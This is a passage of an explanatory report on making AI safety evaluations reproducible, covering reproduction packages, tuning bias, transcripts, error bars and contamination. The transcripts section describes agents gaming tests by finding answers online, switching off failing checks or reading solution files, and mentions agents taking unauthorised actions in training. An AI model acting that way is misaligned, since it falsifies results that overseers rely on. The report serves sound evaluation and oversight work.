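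The network's guidance has exclusions that matter a great deal for safety. NAAIMES leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. An evaluator can apply most of the record-keeping advice to a jailbreak benchmark, but the guidance doesn't mention recording an attacker's budget or a filter's threshold. It also excludes interpretation, which the NIST draft and the Canadian post both cover.

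Some of these gaps may close. UK AISI says the network will next give particular attention to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift studies, with comments open until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft framework for designing custom assessments, and NIST also has the documentation templates by Amironesei and Dunietz. Evaluators who want to follow NIST therefore have to combine several unfinished documents.

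The EU code has the most legal weight. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the conditions of the test, and externally valid if it also holds in real use. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act still obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and those that don't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

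Signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. An evaluation could therefore meet the reproducibility requirement even if no one outside the company and the regulator could repeat it.

### The contents of a reproduction package

A reproduction package is the set of files and records that lets another tester repeat an evaluation. The table lists what a complete package would contain. Most entries appear in guidance from NAAIMES or ISED.

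| Record | Details | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Exact version, test dates, hosting provider, safeguards on or off | Somebody repeats the test on an updated model and blames the original testers for the difference |
| Harness and commit | Software, version and commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the program | A bug fix changes the score for no visible reason |
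| Items | The items or their identifiers, when their authors wrote them, and any exclusions | Two testers use different subsets under one benchmark name |
| Prompts | System prompt, templates and worked examples | The model misreads the task or refuses more often |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, related settings and reasoning effort | A repeat at low effort understates what the model can do |
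| Tools and limits | Internet access, other tools, and caps on tokens and time | One model looks up the answers while another runs out of tokens |
| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold and error rates against human labels | A change of judge looks like a change in the model |
| Number of runs | Runs per item and the rule for combining them | Readers compare a best-of-five score with an average |
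| Transcripts | Full inputs and outputs of the model and the judge | Nobody can tell whether two testers got different answers or graded them differently |
| Analysis code | The program that turns verdicts into published figures | Two people calculate different scores from the same verdicts |
| Tuning log | Every change, the reason for it and its effect | Readers can't distinguish a first attempt from the best of 50 |

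The date matters even when the items are fixed, because correct answers can change over time. ISED's example is a question about who is currently prime minister of Canada.

A version number doesn't guarantee that two testers used the same model. NAAIMES warns that a host may serve a degraded model because of compressed weights, software bugs or a misconfigured chat template. It advises evaluators to check for this by comparing results on a small exploratory set with the developer's published scores. But it suggests using about two to five items, which is too few. A healthy model with 80% accuracy is about as likely to get exactly three of five items right (20%) as a model degraded to 40% accuracy (23%). The check would catch a model that produces gibberish, but detecting a less severe fault requires perhaps 100 items.

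### Two correct scores for one model

Records of the harness, prompts and tools matter most when a tester has adapted that setup to one model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). Someone who knew only the model, the benchmark and the 100% score would probably run the standard setup, get about 70% and suspect an error.

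Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade answers the same way in every comparison, but to choose how they generate the answers according to their purpose. To compare models under common conditions, they should hold the setup constant, so 70.3% is the relevant figure. To find out what a model can do, they should look for the setup that suits it best, which makes 100% the better estimate.

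Mixing standard and adapted scores would reverse a ranking. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra is therefore nine points behind when both models use that setup, but 21 points ahead if a reader takes its adapted score. To compare fairly what the two models can do, somebody would have to adapt the setup for Claude with similar effort.

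ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but a 30-point gap on a test of a dangerous skill could determine whether the developer adds safeguards.

### Changes made while tuning

Adapting a setup means trying several versions, and the best score among them is likely to be too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Chance typically moves each score by about five percentage points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 59% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller because prompts tend to succeed on the same items, but repeating the test of the best prompt with new items would still usually give a lower score.

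This kind of tuning leads a red team to overstate the danger when it selects its best attack, and a developer to overstate safety when it selects its best filter.

NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends dividing the items into three sets: a few for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also recommends that evaluators not look at the final-score set until they have finished tuning, and that they document how they made the split.

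This advice makes results on small benchmarks less precise. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 items, but 13 to 15 points if only 40 to 60 items remain for the final test. A private test of 33 questions, such as the one in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report, would have only seven to ten left for the final test. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. For a small safety test, it would make more sense to tune on a different public benchmark and save all the private items for the final run.

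A log shows what happened during tuning, but evaluators write it themselves and can leave out embarrassing attempts. Preregistration makes this harder because evaluators document and approve their plan before testing the model. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for both preregistration and reporting. Two of the co-authors work at the EU's AI Office, so the protocol could plausibly influence how the EU interprets its reproducibility requirement.

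### Transcripts and a failed reproduction

Transcripts can show that a score is wrong even when a repeat test would reproduce it, such as when an agent exploits a loophole in the test. NAAIMES lists examples such as finding the answers online, switching off a check that the agent's code fails, and reading solution files left in the test environment. NIST built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for this behaviour, which it could do only because it had kept them.

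The tool also acts as a judge, since three language models read each transcript and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that a problem occurred (NIST, 2025). The published results include cases with an average rating of at least 5. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate such scanners against human labels, as they would a judge that grades answers.

Researchers can also use transcripts to answer questions that the original testers didn't ask. Princeton CITP researchers checked transcripts from a customer service benchmark for broken rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which the benchmark's accuracy scores didn't show. However, the NIST draft treats releasing transcripts only as an emerging practice, and advises evaluators to "consider" publishing results for each item.

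Developers also have reason to keep these records for incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting and retaining evidence, for cases in which an agent takes serious unauthorised actions during training or testing. A developer that stores full transcripts for this purpose already has most of what an outside reviewer would need.

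The failed reproduction that led to StrongREJECT shows why transcripts matter for jailbreak research. Souly and colleagues got mostly vacuous answers from GPT-4. They and the original testers may have graded similar answers differently, or GPT-4 may have given different answers because OpenAI had updated it or because the prompts differed. With transcripts from both tests, one set of graders could mark all the answers without knowing which test they came from. The original grading would be at fault if these graders found the original answers equally vacuous, but if they found them harmful, the cause would be the model or the prompts.

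Pozzobon and colleagues could separate a change in Perspective's scoring from a change in the text because they rescored the original text. They couldn't have done so if they had generated new text with the same language models.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar items

Even a perfect package won't produce exactly the same score every time, so a reproducer needs to know how large a difference to expect. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider set of similar items that the benchmark could have included.

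The error bars differ because the two quantities have different sources of random variation. If a model answers the same items again, its score can change only because its answers vary between runs. If it answers new items, the score also depends on which items are drawn, because some sets are easier than others.

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting item i right. For n items with k runs each, let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures inconsistency on single items, and let B be the variance of pᵢ between items. Then

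standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / nk)

standard error of generalized accuracy = √(B / n + W / nk).

Suppose a model gets 60% of items right on every attempt, 20% wrong on every attempt and the other 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.16. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
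| 100 items, one run each | ±4.4 | ±9.0 |
| 100 items, four runs each | ±2.2 | ±8.1 |
| 100 items, 100 runs each | ±0.4 | ±7.9 |
| 400 items, one run each | ±2.2 | ±4.5 |

Extra runs can make benchmark accuracy as precise as a tester likes, but they hardly help with generalized accuracy, which requires more items.

Reproducing a result means comparing two scores, each with its own error, so the margin is about 1.4 times larger than for a single score. If both testers run the same 100 items once, their scores should usually be within about 6 points of each other. If the second tester writes 100 new items of the same kind, the scores can differ by almost 13 points through chance alone. A drop from 70% to 60% would therefore suggest a changed setup if the items were the same, but could be due to chance if they were new.

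In ISED's example of a confidence interval for generalized accuracy, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. ISED describes this as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, but that range is slightly too narrow because the interval is for the model's underlying accuracy. A repeat score also has its own sampling error and could plausibly fall between about 73% and 93%.

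ISED also warns against ranking a model with 87 correct answers above one with 83, because their intervals overlap. The warning is right in this case, but overlap is a crude test when two models answer the same questions. If another model got the same 83 questions right plus six more, its interval would be 81% to 94%, which still overlaps with the interval for the model with 83. Yet six gains and no losses would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Readers can make this comparison only if the testers publish results for each question.

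Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that a language model gets an item right equal the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a common distribution. The researchers applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages and had narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

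The technique can also show why two equal scores may not be equally reproducible. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. One set consisted of word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models' results varied more from run to run on each logic question than on each table question, so a tester would need more runs of the logic questions to get an equally stable benchmark score.

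Generalized accuracy covers only items similar to those in the benchmark. Its error bars, like those for a detector's recall, don't account for new kinds of attack, no matter how many items the testers used.

### Contamination and private test items

Publishing every item makes a test easy to repeat, but later models may train on the published items and score higher on them than on new ones, a problem known as contamination. In a safety benchmark, a model could learn to refuse the published requests while still answering similar ones, which would make it look safer than it is.

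Dataset creators can include a canary string, a unique piece of text, to help detect whether a model has trained on the dataset. ISED mentions this method but doubts that anyone can keep public material out of training data. It favours withholding a large proportion of the items, because developers can also use released items to generate similar questions for training. It gives no percentage and calls the right amount an open question.

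Contamination can also happen during a test if a model searches the internet and finds the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the NIST draft treats internet access as an especially important choice. Turning off access prevents this contamination, but a tester who wants to know how an agent performs in ordinary use may have to leave it on and check the transcripts.

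Private items can reveal contamination if the maker divides the items at random into public and private sets. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 public items and 75% on 100 private ones. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A 5-point gap would exceed its margin of error only if each set had about 330 items. If the maker wrote the private items later or made them harder on purpose, the gap could reflect their difficulty instead of contamination.

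NIST's own testing service, AI Technology Evaluation, grades models on secret data that is exclusive to the service, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

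ISED recommends staged access, in which the developer of the tested model, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public each receive a different level of detail. This limits what outsiders can check.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Cost to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All items public | Repeat the whole test and inspect every item | Scores for newer models may be inflated |
| Random sample public, the rest private | Repeat part of the test and check the code | Can't confirm the headline score; the small sample has a wide margin of error |
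| All items private, tested by their owner | Submit another model to the same test | Can't find ambiguous items or wrong answer keys |
| Full access for trusted bodies | Read their account of a repeat test | Depends on who gets access and what they may publish |

Wrong answer keys are the most serious problem with private items, because every repeat of the test will contain the same mistakes. Statistical checks help a little. Keller and colleagues' method estimates each item's difficulty, and an item that strong models fail and weak models pass may have a wrong answer in the key. The owner can publish the results for each item under a code number, so outsiders can look for such patterns and recalculate the headline score without seeing the questions.

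Private items also make it hard to prove that a test stayed the same. An owner can solve this by publishing, before testing, a cryptographic hash of the item file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the owner retires the benchmark and releases the items, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that these were the items used. Contamination no longer matters at that point, and outsiders can check the answer key. This doesn't work for dangerous chemical or biological questions, which the owner can never release.
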